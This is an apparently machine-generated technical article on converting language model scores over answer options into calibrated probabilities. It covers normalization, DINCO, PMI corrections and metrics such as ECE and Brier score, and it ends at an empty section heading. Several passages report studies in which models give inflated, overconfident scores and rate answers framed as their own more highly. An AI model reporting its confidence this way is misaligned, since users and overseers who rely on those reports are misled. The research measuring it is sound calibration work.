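# Converting language model scores over answer options into calibrated probabilities

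## Scores, credences and the need for conversion

When a question comes with a list of possible answers, a language model can assign each answer a number, called an option score. Option scores look like measures of how likely each answer is to be right, but they often break the rules of probability, so users must convert them before treating them as probabilities. The scores matter to anyone deciding how far to trust an answer or when to pass a case to a human, and to researchers testing whether a model reports its uncertainty honestly.

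Suppose a question has four possible answers, A, B, C and D, exactly one of which is right. A researcher uses a separate prompt for each answer to ask the model whether it is correct (separate elicitation), and gets scores of 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20. Their sum, the raw total, is 2.0, but the probabilities of the four answers must sum to 1. So if the model has coherent credences, meaning degrees of belief from 0 to 1, these scores can't all be those credences. There is more than one way to make the scores sum to 1. Dividing each by 2.0 lowers A to 0.45. Subtracting about 0.267 from each, and setting D to zero because a probability can't be negative, lowers A to about 0.63. A is therefore probably wrong under the first method but probably right under the second, and the four scores alone don't determine which method to use.

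A raw total of 2.0, or 200%, is quite ordinary. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open-weight models for their confidence in each option separately, using four-option questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. When the answer appeared in the user's message, the totals averaged over the models ranged from roughly 135% to 243%, depending on the elicitation method. When the prompt presented the answer as the model's own, they ranged from 198% to 315%. An answer's apparent source doesn't affect whether it is true, so at least part of the excess comes from the prompt. GPT-5.2 also gave higher confidence to answers framed as its own.

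### How a model produces option scores

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number $z_i$, called a logit, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into next-token probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The next-token probabilities always sum to 1 over the whole vocabulary. Whether the option scores also sum to 1 depends on which of these probabilities a researcher uses and how many prompts they come from.

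The simplest method shows all the options in one prompt, labels them with letters, and takes the probability of each letter as the next token. All four scores come from a single distribution, so their total can't exceed 1. It falls short of 1 by the off-option mass, which is the probability that lands on tokens other than the four letters, such as the first word of a preamble. This shortfall is usually small. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found that lettered options plus one worked example brought the total near 1 in all six models they tried. But a total near 1 doesn't guarantee good answers. Two of those models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate in the prompt format that gave the lowest total.

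Letter probabilities have a different weakness in models that reason in writing before they answer. By the time such a model writes its answer, the reasoning has usually determined what it will be, so the answer's tokens have high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* using HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Their reasoning model was right 63% of the time, but the average probability of its answer tokens exceeded its accuracy by about 36 percentage points. On this set, these probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other confidence measure in the comparison.

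Instead of a letter, a researcher can score the text of the answer. The probability that the model writes the string $y = y_1 \dots y_k$ after the prompt $x$ is a product over its tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} P(y_t \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{t-1})$$

These scores also total at most 1, provided that no option is the beginning of another. If the options include "2" and "20", every reply of "20" may also count towards "2". The toolkit described in the *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) avoids this by adding an end marker to every option, which makes "2, then stop" and "20, then stop" separate events.

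String totals can fall far below 1 because the same answer can be written in many ways. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that "computer" and "PC" split the same probability even though only one of them is on the list. Most of the improvement comes from showing the model the list. On MMLU, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the total averaged 0% when the prompt contained neither the question nor the options, and 67% when it contained only the options. Adding the question raised the total by only about three more percentage points.

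Longer strings also tend to score lower because their probabilities are products of more factors below 1. EleutherAI, a research group that maintains a widely used evaluation program, lists several corrections, such as dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens or bytes. However, a per-token average is no longer the probability of any event, according to the program's manual. Four such averages, converted back into numbers between 0 and 1, can add up to anything up to 4.

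P(True), the kind of score in the running example, comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). They show the model a question and one proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the probability of "true". Other researchers ask for "yes" or "no". Within one prompt, the probabilities of "true" and "false" can sum to 1. But the probabilities of "true" from the four separate prompts don't have to, so their total can be anywhere from 0 to 4.

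When exactly one option is correct, a model's separate probabilities for the options can add up to more or less than 1. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked separate yes/no questions about three labels, exactly one of which applied, for 160 short texts. The totals averaged 1.14 for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and 0.71 for the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, scored by its next-token probabilities. Bringing these averages to 1 would mean lowering Jev's probabilities overall and raising Qwen's.

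A model can also state its confidence by writing out a probability as a number. If each option is elicited separately, these probabilities need not sum to 1, as with P(True). They are also coarse. In 960 answers from Qwen, Li and colleagues found eight distinct values, and 70% of the answers were either 0.95 or 0.05. Joint elicitation asks for the probabilities of all options in one prompt, so the model can make them sum to 1, but it doesn't always do so. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for such lists and still had to rescale those that didn't sum to 1.

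Totals deviate most from 1 on open questions. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) had a Qwen model answer each of 1,500 factual questions 16 times, then asked it how confident it was in each answer. Summed over the distinct answers to a question, stated confidence differed from 1 by 5.055 on average, and P(True) by 4.132. A total can fall below 1 by at most 1, so nearly all of this difference comes from totals above 1, which arose because the model was close to certain of several different answers to the same question.

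An alternative is to sample the model many times, group the replies by meaning, and use each answer's share of the samples as its score. The shares sum to 1 over all the answers that appeared, but to less than 1 over a fixed list of options if some replies match none of them. Small samples also give coarse scores. An answer with a 2% chance of appearing in any one sample will be absent from all 16 samples about 72% of the time, and will then score zero.

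The choice among these scores comes before conversion, which doesn't remove the differences between them. Li and colleagues compared Qwen's yes/no scores with the probabilities it gave the same labels in a lettered question. The two differed by 0.131 on average, and by 0.085 after the yes/no scores were rescaled to sum to 1. For Jev, rescaling slightly widened the gap, from 0.091 to 0.096. The choice of score can even change the top answer. In *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation*, Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran five scoring methods on the same items with four older models and found that no method was the most accurate for all four.

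### What the converted number is supposed to be

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a model has to predict the next toss. If its training rewarded correct predictions, it should write "heads" every time, so the chance that it writes "heads" is close to 1. The probability that best predicts the toss is 0.7. The model's own credence could be a third number, say 0.8, if its training text led it to overestimate how often coins land heads. All three are probabilities of "heads", and a conversion can target any of them.

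The coin example comes from Wagner and Abend (2025), with figures added. *Express Your Doubts* argues that researchers constantly mistake the chance that a model emits an answer for the chance that the answer is true. It also separates two tasks in which a model emits words: continuing a text and answering a question about it. When the model continues "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often writers continue that way. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, the model should put nearly all the probability on the single best answer.

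Matta and colleagues formalize a similar distinction. Let $c(x, y)$ be the model's credence that $y$ is the correct answer to $x$, and $g(x, y)$ the chance that a sampled reply means $y$. The randomness in $g$ comes from the sampling procedure, while $c$ expresses uncertainty about the world. Treating sample shares as credences therefore requires assuming that $g = c$, which they call sampling faithfulness. They use $c$ as a standard for judging the scores and don't assume that real models have a coherent $c$.

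The probability that a model gives an answer can be close to the probability that the answer is correct when the model has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict large amounts of text. Kadavath and colleagues found that the letter probabilities of their largest such model matched its accuracy well on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Later training, which teaches a model to give good responses, widens the gap between the two probabilities. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the chat version of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 was slightly more accurate than the pretrained version (83.2% versus 81.4%), but its calibration error (defined below) was more than three times as large (0.137 versus 0.040).

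This is what Wagner and Abend would predict. They call the usual complaint of overconfidence a category error because emission probabilities were never supposed to equal the chance of being right. They seem correct about the aim of training but too pessimistic about how useful the numbers are. Kadavath and colleagues took a model tuned on human feedback, flattened its distribution with a single fitted constant, and largely restored calibration on three evaluations, so its emission probabilities still carried information about the truth, but on the wrong scale.

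In the running example, what counts as a good conversion depends on the target. If the target is the chance that the model emits A, the four yes/no judgements are the wrong data, and sampling answers would be better. If the target is the truth, a researcher can check the converted numbers against an answer key. Credence is harder to check because a model can hold a mistaken belief. When the converted numbers disagree with the answer key, the key alone can't show whether the conversion was bad or the model's belief was wrong.

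### Measuring the quality of probabilities

A forecaster is calibrated when its probabilities agree with frequencies: of the answers it gives 70%, about 70% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin $B_m$ between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

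$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Kadavath and colleagues calculate ECE using ten bins with equal numbers of predictions and count only the top answer to each question. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and count all four options, so the two papers' figures aren't comparable. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so Michael and colleagues report overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy. Their 11 models had an average confidence of 88% in their top answers and were right on 79% of questions, an overconfidence of nine points.

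Two other measures score each prediction by itself. Let $q$ be the probability given to an answer, and let $a$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average of $(q-a)^2$. Log loss is the average of $-a\ln q-(1-a)\ln(1-q)$. Lower is better for both, and both are proper scoring rules, penalties whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports its true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected penalty is

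$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

and only the first term depends on the report, so $q=p$ is best. Log loss has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives zero to an answer that turns out right pays an infinite penalty, which is awkward for any conversion that produces zeros.

When options are exclusive, researchers often shorten log loss to $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the value given to the right answer. This formula is valid only after the scores have been converted to sum to 1. Otherwise, a model that gave 1.0 to every option of every question would have zero loss. Using the formula on raw scores can also make conversion look harmful: if A is right, the raw 0.90 has a loss of 0.105, while the 0.45 obtained by division has a loss of 0.799.

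AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only the ordering of scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement, because a forecaster can meet it without separating answers that are likely to be right from those that are not. For example, two calibrated forecasters judge the same 100 answers, of which 60 are right. One gives every answer a probability of 0.6. The other gives 0.9 to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.3 to the other 50, of which 15 are right.

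| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.673 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 for half, 0.3 for half | 0 | 0.15 | 0.468 | 0.81 |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the constant one gives every answer the same probability. Matta and colleagues use such a predictor to argue that calibration is insufficient. On four-option questions, giving every option 0.25 yields an ECE of exactly zero over all options, since one option in four is right. A conversion that only flattens the scores can therefore improve ECE while discarding information, and that loss will show up in the Brier score or log loss.

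### Exclusive and exhaustive options

A raw total of 2.0 is a mistake only if the options are exclusive (no two can both be right) and exhaustive (one of them must be right). Suppose the question is where somebody was born, and the model gives the same scores as in the running example, with 0.90 for Europe, 0.60 for France, 0.30 for Germany and 0.20 for Paris. These scores are coherent because France and Germany together account for Europe's 0.90, and Paris is part of France. Dividing them by 2.0 would, for no reason, make a European birth less likely than not.

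Overlap can be harder to spot. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which are the same answer in different words. A researcher should merge such answers before adding up their scores, which is why Matta and colleagues define credence over meanings instead of strings. Other questions have many different correct answers. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of asking for a composite integer between 1 and 100, which has 74 correct answers. A model that is good at arithmetic should give each of them a score near 1, and forcing the scores to sum to 1 would reduce each to about 0.014.

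If the list is not exhaustive, normalizing the scores can make the probabilities too high. Suppose the right answer is missing and the model gives the four listed options appropriately low scores of 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. Dividing by their total, 0.10, raises the first option to 0.50. That is ten times too high as an unconditional probability, but it is valid as the probability of the option given that the answer is on the list. The toolkit's manual describes its own softmax over candidates as this kind of conditional probability.

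Adding "none of the above" makes any list of options exhaustive in principle, but when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with it, accuracy fell sharply and calibration got worse. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose it too rarely even with 20 worked examples.

The prompt also needs to state that the options exclude one another. A yes/no question in its own prompt encourages the model to judge whether that answer is acceptable in absolute terms, while a lettered question requires a comparison. This ambiguity may explain some of the excess in raw totals, but it can't explain all of it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues displayed all four options in every prompt. Li and colleagues stated in every prompt that exactly one label applies, and Jev's scores still totalled more than 1 on 159 of 160 items.

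## Dividing each score by the total

The simplest conversion is the proportional rule, which divides each option score $s_i$ by the raw total:

$$q_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

In the running example, dividing each score by the total turns 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20 into 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. This keeps the ratio between every pair of scores the same, so A's score is still 1.5 times B's. No other rule does this, because only one set of numbers has those ratios and sums to 1. The rule is a common default, used for example by Michael and colleagues for their rescaling.

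Dividing by the total keeps the ratios between scores but changes the options' odds by different factors. An option's odds are its probability divided by the probability that it is wrong. A's odds fall from 9 to about 0.82, a factor of 11, while D's fall from 0.25 to 0.11, a factor of 2.25. Whether to keep the ratios depends on why the total differed from 1.

### Letter probabilities and off-option mass

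The case for the rule is strongest for letter probabilities, where dividing by the total is ordinary conditioning. If $S$ is the set of listed letters, the probability of letter $i$ given that the next token is one of them is

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{z_j}}$$

The second equality holds because every $p$ has the same denominator, a sum over the whole vocabulary, which cancels. So applying softmax to the four option logits alone gives the same result as the proportional rule.

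Treating the result as the probability that the model would eventually choose each option requires an assumption about what it would choose after starting with some other token. Suppose the letters A to D have probabilities of 0.54, 0.27, 0.06 and 0.03, and the other 0.10 falls on "The", the start of "The answer is". Division gives A 0.60, which is correct if the model would choose among the letters in the same proportions after writing "The answer is". If it would always choose B at that point, A's final probability would be 0.54 and B's would be 0.37. In general, an option's final probability can range from $p_i$ to $p_i$ plus the off-option mass, and division gives one value in that range.

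Wiegreffe and colleagues use these limits to show when probability outside the options can't change the top answer. In their example, a model gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. Even if all of the remaining 0.10 went to synonyms of "puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45. When the prompt contained the options and two worked examples, instruction-tuned models met this condition on at least 95% of questions in each of three datasets. The condition establishes which answer is on top but not its exact probability, which for "whirlpool bath" could be anything from 0.55 to 0.65.

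When the off-option mass is large, discarding it can hide what the model was about to do. Option A gets 0.75 whether its letter has 0.72 out of a total of 0.96 or 0.03 out of 0.04. In the second case, the model would begin with something other than an option letter 96% of the time. That could be a refusal, an answer missing from the list, or a harmless opening such as "Certainly" or "Sure", which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe as usual for chat models. A refusal may be a sign of uncertainty, and a missing answer means that the list isn't exhaustive, but a polite opening isn't evidence of either. The converted numbers can't distinguish these cases, so the raw total is worth recording next to them.

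Some researchers don't divide by the total. *I-CALM* (2026) measures the confidence of GPT-4o mini on 7,870 multiple-choice questions by the undivided probability of the chosen letter. In the second case above, this would give a confidence of 0.03. Without the division, a low total still lowers the score, but a model that was likely to begin with a polite phrase instead of a letter would appear extremely doubtful about its answer.

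### Why separate scores might share a factor

With yes/no judgements, researchers often divide twice. Within each prompt, they divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", which is conditioning again. They then divide the four results by their total. This second division is not conditioning, because the results come from separate prompts. Justifying it requires a separate explanation of why the total is too high.

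Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) introduce a method called DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence) in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. They start from what they call suggestibility, which is a model's tendency to accept a claim it knows little about because the claim is in the prompt. For example, a model that doesn't know the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to a birth year of 1980 and also 60% to 1990. They point out that suggestibility isn't necessarily irrational, since someone making a claim can be some evidence for it.

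They model the effect as multiplication. Let $c_i$ be the model's credence in answer $i$, and suppose that its score is $s_i = \beta c_i$. The factor $\beta$ can vary from question to question, but all rival answers to one question share it. If the answers are exclusive and exhaustive and the credences are coherent, the credences sum to 1, so

$$\sum_i s_i = \beta \sum_i c_i = \beta, \qquad c_i = \frac{s_i}{\beta} = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

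The raw total therefore estimates the inflation, and dividing each score by it recovers the credences. In the running example, $\beta$ is 2.0 and the model's credence in A is 0.45. The argument for a shared factor is that rival answers depend on the same local knowledge. For example, a model with no information about the actor is equally uninformed about every birth year.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested part of this account on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, with ten candidate answers per question. If a lack of knowledge inflates scores, the totals should be higher on questions the model gets wrong. If the model instead gives every candidate a low score when it lacks the answer, the totals should be near 1 when it is right and near 0 when it is wrong. Qwen3-8B did have some totals near 0 on questions it got wrong, but the mean and median totals were higher on those questions than on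 the ones it got right. GPT-4.1 showed the same trend on SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions chosen to challenge frontier models.

This is decent evidence that inflation increases with ignorance across questions, although correctness is a noisy measure of knowledge because a guess can be right. It doesn't show that the rival answers to a single question are inflated by the same factor, which the division requires.

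### DINCO in practice

An open question has no list of options, so DINCO has the model generate alternative answers, called distractors. It finds them with beam search, which extends several likely partial answers in parallel to produce distinct answers to which the model assigns high probability. For models available only through an API, DINCO approximates beam search using the top token probabilities, or prompts the model for a list of guesses. The model then judges each answer in a separate prompt.

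Some distractors overlap with one another or with the main answer, so a small classifier estimates whether one statement entails or contradicts another. If the main answer has score $s_0$ and the distractors have scores $s_k$, the divisor is

$$\beta = \max\Bigl(1,\; s_0 + \sum_k s_k\,u_k\,v_k\Bigr)$$

The weight $u_k$ is 1 divided by the sum of the probabilities that each distractor, including $k$ itself, entails distractor $k$. Two wordings of the same answer therefore each count about half. The weight $v_k$ is the estimated probability that distractor $k$ contradicts the main answer, averaged over both orders of the pair.

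One TriviaQA question asks what Carla kept in her cello case in the film *The Living Daylights*. Qwen3-8B answered "A gun" with a confidence of 1.00, but it also gave 1.00 to "A bomb" and "A stash of drugs", and 0.92 to "A set of keys". "A jar of pickles" and "A jar of pickled gherkins" each had about half weight in the total, and "A secret weapon" had almost none because a gun could be one. Dividing by the weighted total of 5.91 lowered the confidence in "A gun" to 0.17.

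Because $\beta$ is never less than 1, DINCO never raises a score. This makes sense when the model generates the list, which may omit the answer it would score highest, but less sense when the list is known to be complete. In the three-label test by Li and colleagues, where Qwen's totals averaged 0.71, this limit would leave most of the shortfall from 1 uncorrected.

The last step averages the normalized score with self-consistency, the share of sampled answers that agree with the main one. It uses both because generating answers and judging them often give different results. In the 1,000-question study, the answer with the highest generation probability matched the one with the highest yes/no score on only 592 questions. The average may predict correctness better than either measure alone, but it mixes an estimate of the model's credence in an answer with an estimate of how often the model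 gives that answer.

The table shows the effect of normalization separately from that of the full method. All scores are P(True). Lower ECE and higher AUROC are better.

| Model | Questions | ECE, raw | ECE, normalized | ECE, full DINCO | AUROC, raw | AUROC, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 0.547 | 0.164 | 0.089 | 0.644 | 0.729 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA | 0.409 | 0.105 | 0.088 | 0.617 | 0.662 |
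| Qwen3-32B | TriviaQA | 0.153 | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.862 | 0.880 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.097 | 0.817 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | TriviaQA | 0.387 | 0.084 | 0.177 | 0.720 | 0.806 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 0.189 | 0.168 | 0.044 | 0.826 | 0.845 |
| Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | 0.300 | 0.218 | 0.121 | 0.702 | 0.791 |

On SimpleQA, division alone accounts for most of the improvement in ECE. On TriviaQA its effect is usually smaller, and it raises Qwen3-32B's ECE. Adding self-consistency helps everywhere except with Qwen3-1.7B, whose ECE rises from 0.084 to 0.177.

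The fall in ECE is weak evidence for the shared factor by itself, because almost any method that lowers confidence will help a model that is overconfident on hard questions. The rise in AUROC for all seven models is more informative. Division can't reorder the answers to one question, so the improvement must come from comparisons between questions, where an answer whose rivals also have high scores moves down relative to one whose rivals have low scores. The raw total therefore contains information about whether the answer is right, which is probably the best empirical argument for dividing by it. But a better ordering doesn't show that the resulting probabilities are on the right scale.

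The results also depend on which answers count as rivals. Without the overlap weights, different wordings of a right answer count as rivals to it. With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, removing the weights raised the ECE of the normalized scores from 0.171 to 0.358, worse than the raw scores' 0.240, and lowered the AUROC from 0.853 to 0.778. Even switching among four classifiers changed the ECE, which ranged from 0.114 to 0.171.

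The converted score also depends on the number of rival answers. One SimpleQA question asks how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. GPT-4.1 answered "2" with a stated confidence of 1.00, and gave at least 0.80 to each of nine other numbers, including the right one, 3. Dividing by the weighted total of 9.56 gives its answer about 0.10, but with only the first five rivals it would have been about 0.17. When nearly all the scores are close to 1, the converted score is roughly 1 divided by the number of answers tried. A credence shouldn't depend on how many answers the researcher chose to try.

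### If unlikely answers gain more

Suppose a model's credences in A, B, C and D are 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and the inflation factors are 1.5, 2.4, 3 and 4. Multiplying each credence by its factor gives 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20, the scores in the running example. The proportional rule would return 0.45 for A, a quarter too low, and 0.10 for D, double the model's credence.

The raw total is an average of the four factors, weighted by credence. Dividing by it therefore makes the probability too low for any option with a below-average factor and too high for any option with an above-average one. If unlikely answers have larger factors than likely ones, the converted probabilities will be too flat. Betting odds often show this pattern, known as favourite-longshot bias, and some of the bookmakers' rules correct for it by reducing unlikely options by a larger proportion.

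We should expect a problem with likely answers because a score can't exceed 1. If a model's credence in an answer is 0.90, for example, a factor of 2 can't apply to it. The same limit means that no converted probability can exceed 1 divided by the raw total. If a model gives the right answer 1.00 and each of three rivals 0.33, division gives the right answer only about 0.50, however sure the model is of it. This may be part of why division hurt Qwen3-32B, whose raw scores had the lowest ECE of the seven models.

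Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that presenting an answer as the model's own instead of the user's raised scores most for a group of wrong answers, from close to 0 to as much as 60%. A shared factor of 2 or 3 would have left these scores close to 0. The comparison pools questions and models, and it concerns a model's bias towards its own answers, which DINCO's prompts avoid by presenting a "candidate answer" in the user's message. Still, it shows that at least one large source of inflation doesn't multiply all scores by the same factor.

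A more direct test would be to reword the prompt for all of a question's options and check whether the ratios between their scores stay the same when the total changes. If the ratios change, the two wordings can't both be inflating the same credences by a factor shared across the options.

There is also a rival explanation for totals above 1. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models deviate from probability theory in systematic ways that resemble human errors. They explain this with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgement in which people estimate a probability from a few mental samples and adjust the estimate towards a prior. In a simple version with a prior of 0.5, every judgement moves a fraction $w$ of the way from the credence to 0.5:

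$$s_i = (1-w)\,c_i + 0.5\,w$$

Four such scores sum to $1+w$. Suppose they are 0.62, 0.32, 0.24 and 0.22, so the total is 1.40 and $w$ is 0.4. Solving for the credences gives 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, while the proportional rule gives option A only 0.44. Both sets of probabilities are coherent, but only the first makes A more likely than not to be right. This version can't be the full explanation either, because it limits the total for four options to 2.0, and some of the averages that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured were above 3. A prior that favours "yes" would allow higher totals.

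### Separate and joint elicitation as tests of coherence

DINCO has to elicit the model's confidence in each candidate separately because it uses the incoherence among those confidences as its signal. Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue that if a prompt displays all the candidates together, the model can make its probabilities sum to 1 by simple arithmetic, whatever its confidence in each. In their experiments, GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.338 when it listed ten guesses with probabilities in one prompt, compared with 0.164 for the normalized separate judgements. But Llama 3.2 3B had a slightly lower ECE with the joint list (0.146 versus 0.168), though its AUROC was much worse.

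Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, measured how much the format affects coherence. They asked three models about future events and looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that each seem fair given the model's probabilities but together guarantee a loss. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 50% to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election and 55% to somebody else winning. Anyone who paid 0.50 and 0.55 for two contracts, each worth 1 if its outcome happened, would lose 0.05 whoever won.

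The test had 30 scenarios, divided equally between events and their negations, nested events (such as a share price falling below $150 or $140), and two wordings of the same event. Across separate chats, violation rates were above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single dialogue, they fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues count any deviation as a violation, however small, so these rates don't measure how incoherent the models were. In the examples they list, the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to between 0.95 and 1.23, much closer to 1 than the totals on many factual questions.

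Filbry and colleagues conclude that modern reasoning models can generally produce coherent probabilities within one dialogue. That is useful to anyone who needs a valid distribution, but it is less informative about the credences the model had before it saw its other answers. Eliciting each probability separately is a more demanding test, but Matta and colleagues explain that a failure could mean either that the model's credences are incoherent or that the scores don't reflect them accurately.

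Scores that sum to 1 can still be incoherent. The shares of sampled responses that give each answer always sum to 1, yet Matta and colleagues found that on 31.0% of two-step questions, the model was more confident in its answer to the whole question than in its answer to the second step when given the first step's answer. This is incoherent because answering the whole question correctly requires getting the second step right. Dividing by the total makes any list of positive scores sum to 1, but it can't guarantee consistency across related questions.

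The newest models sometimes give probabilities that sum to about 1 even when each option gets a separate prompt. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, short records such as a pump's inspection log, and used separate calls to ask for the probability of each possible fault. For every model, the median difference between the total and 1 was at most 0.02, so dividing by the total would usually change almost nothing. This fits the suggestibility account, since the evidence was in the prompt and the models didn't have to judge unfamiliar claims from memory. But these models are also newer than those in the DINCO experiments and reasoned before answering, so the cause isn't clear.

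Some of the same models were still incoherent in a way that normalization barely affects. A model's probability that the pump will fail should equal the average of its failure probabilities under each fault, weighted by the probability it gives each fault. Across all of Potash's scenarios, the two values differed on average by 0.08 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Near 50%, those gaps are about 2 and 9 percentage points. Rescaling the probabilities of the hidden causes to sum to 1 reduced the average gap by at most 0.07 for any model.

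## Correcting for the length, wording and position of options

Dividing each option's score by the total keeps the ratios between scores, including any errors in them. Some researchers consider those errors the main problem, so they correct the scores before making them sum to 1. A string's probability measures how likely the model is to write that text, which depends on the text's length and wording as well as on whether it answers the question. The probability of an option's letter depends partly on which letter it is.

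Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, give the example of asking which of several quotations comes from *Macbeth*. Shakespeare's phrasing is unusual, so the right quotation may score lower than the other options even if the model can identify it.

### Length and wording

Corrections for the disadvantage of long answers start from the logarithm of the probability, because the product over tokens then becomes a sum. For an answer $y$ with $k$ tokens and $b$ bytes (one byte per letter or space in plain English), the summed score and its two averages are

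$$s_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{t-1}), \qquad s_{\text{token}} = \frac{s_{\text{sum}}}{k}, \qquad s_{\text{byte}} = \frac{s_{\text{sum}}}{b}$$

EleutherAI's evaluation program reports the average per byte but not the average per token. Two models that give every string the same probability could still have different averages per token because they split text into tokens differently.

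Language models split probability among synonyms, a problem Holtzman and colleagues call surface form competition. Neither average is designed to correct for this. Asked for the most populous country in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the answer options include "U.S. of A." instead of "USA", "Canada" gets the higher probability, because few people write "U.S. of A."

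Wiegreffe and colleagues define the amount of competition exactly. Let $G_y$ be the set of all strings that mean the same as option $y$, including $y$ itself. The competition is the probability that falls on unlisted synonyms of the options:

$$\sum_y \bigl[P(G_y \mid x) - P(y \mid x)\bigr] \;\le\; 1 - \sum_y P(y \mid x)$$

The left side is hard to calculate because nobody can list every synonym, but it can't exceed one minus the total probability of the listed strings.

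Holtzman and colleagues correct for wording by dividing an answer's probability by its probability without the question. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the question and the answer:

$$s_{\text{PMI}} = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_0)}$$

Here $x_0$ is a short prompt that sets the context without asking the question, such as "the answer is:". They use such a prompt because their estimates of an answer's probability without any context varied wildly.

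The ratio removes the effect of wording under one assumption. A string's probability is the probability of its meaning multiplied by the share of that meaning's probability that goes to this particular wording. If the share is the same with and without the question, it cancels:

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_0)} = \frac{P(G_y \mid x)\, P(y \mid G_y)}{P(G_y \mid x_0)\, P(y \mid G_y)} = \frac{P(G_y \mid x)}{P(G_y \mid x_0)}$$

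This example compares the four scores on a question from Holtzman and colleagues about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with three of its options and invented figures. After the question, the model gives "Cup" a probability of 0.02, "Puddle" 0.01 and "Whirlpool bath" 0.001. Without the question, it gives them 0.01, 0.001 and 0.00001. The options have 1, 2 and 4 tokens, and 3, 6 and 14 bytes. The table lists each score, with a probability in brackets calculated by exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by their sum. The probabilities in some rows don't sum exactly to 1 because of rounding.

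| Score | Cup | Puddle | Whirlpool bath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | −3.91 (0.65) | −4.61 (0.32) | −6.91 (0.03) |
| Average per token | −3.91 (0.07) | −2.30 (0.34) | −1.73 (0.60) |
| Average per byte | −1.30 (0.20) | −0.77 (0.34) | −0.49 (0.45) |
| PMI | 0.69 (0.02) | 2.30 (0.09) | 4.61 (0.89) |

The summed score ranks the bath last. All three corrections rank it first, but the probabilities they give it range from 0.45 to 0.89.

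### How much the text corrections help

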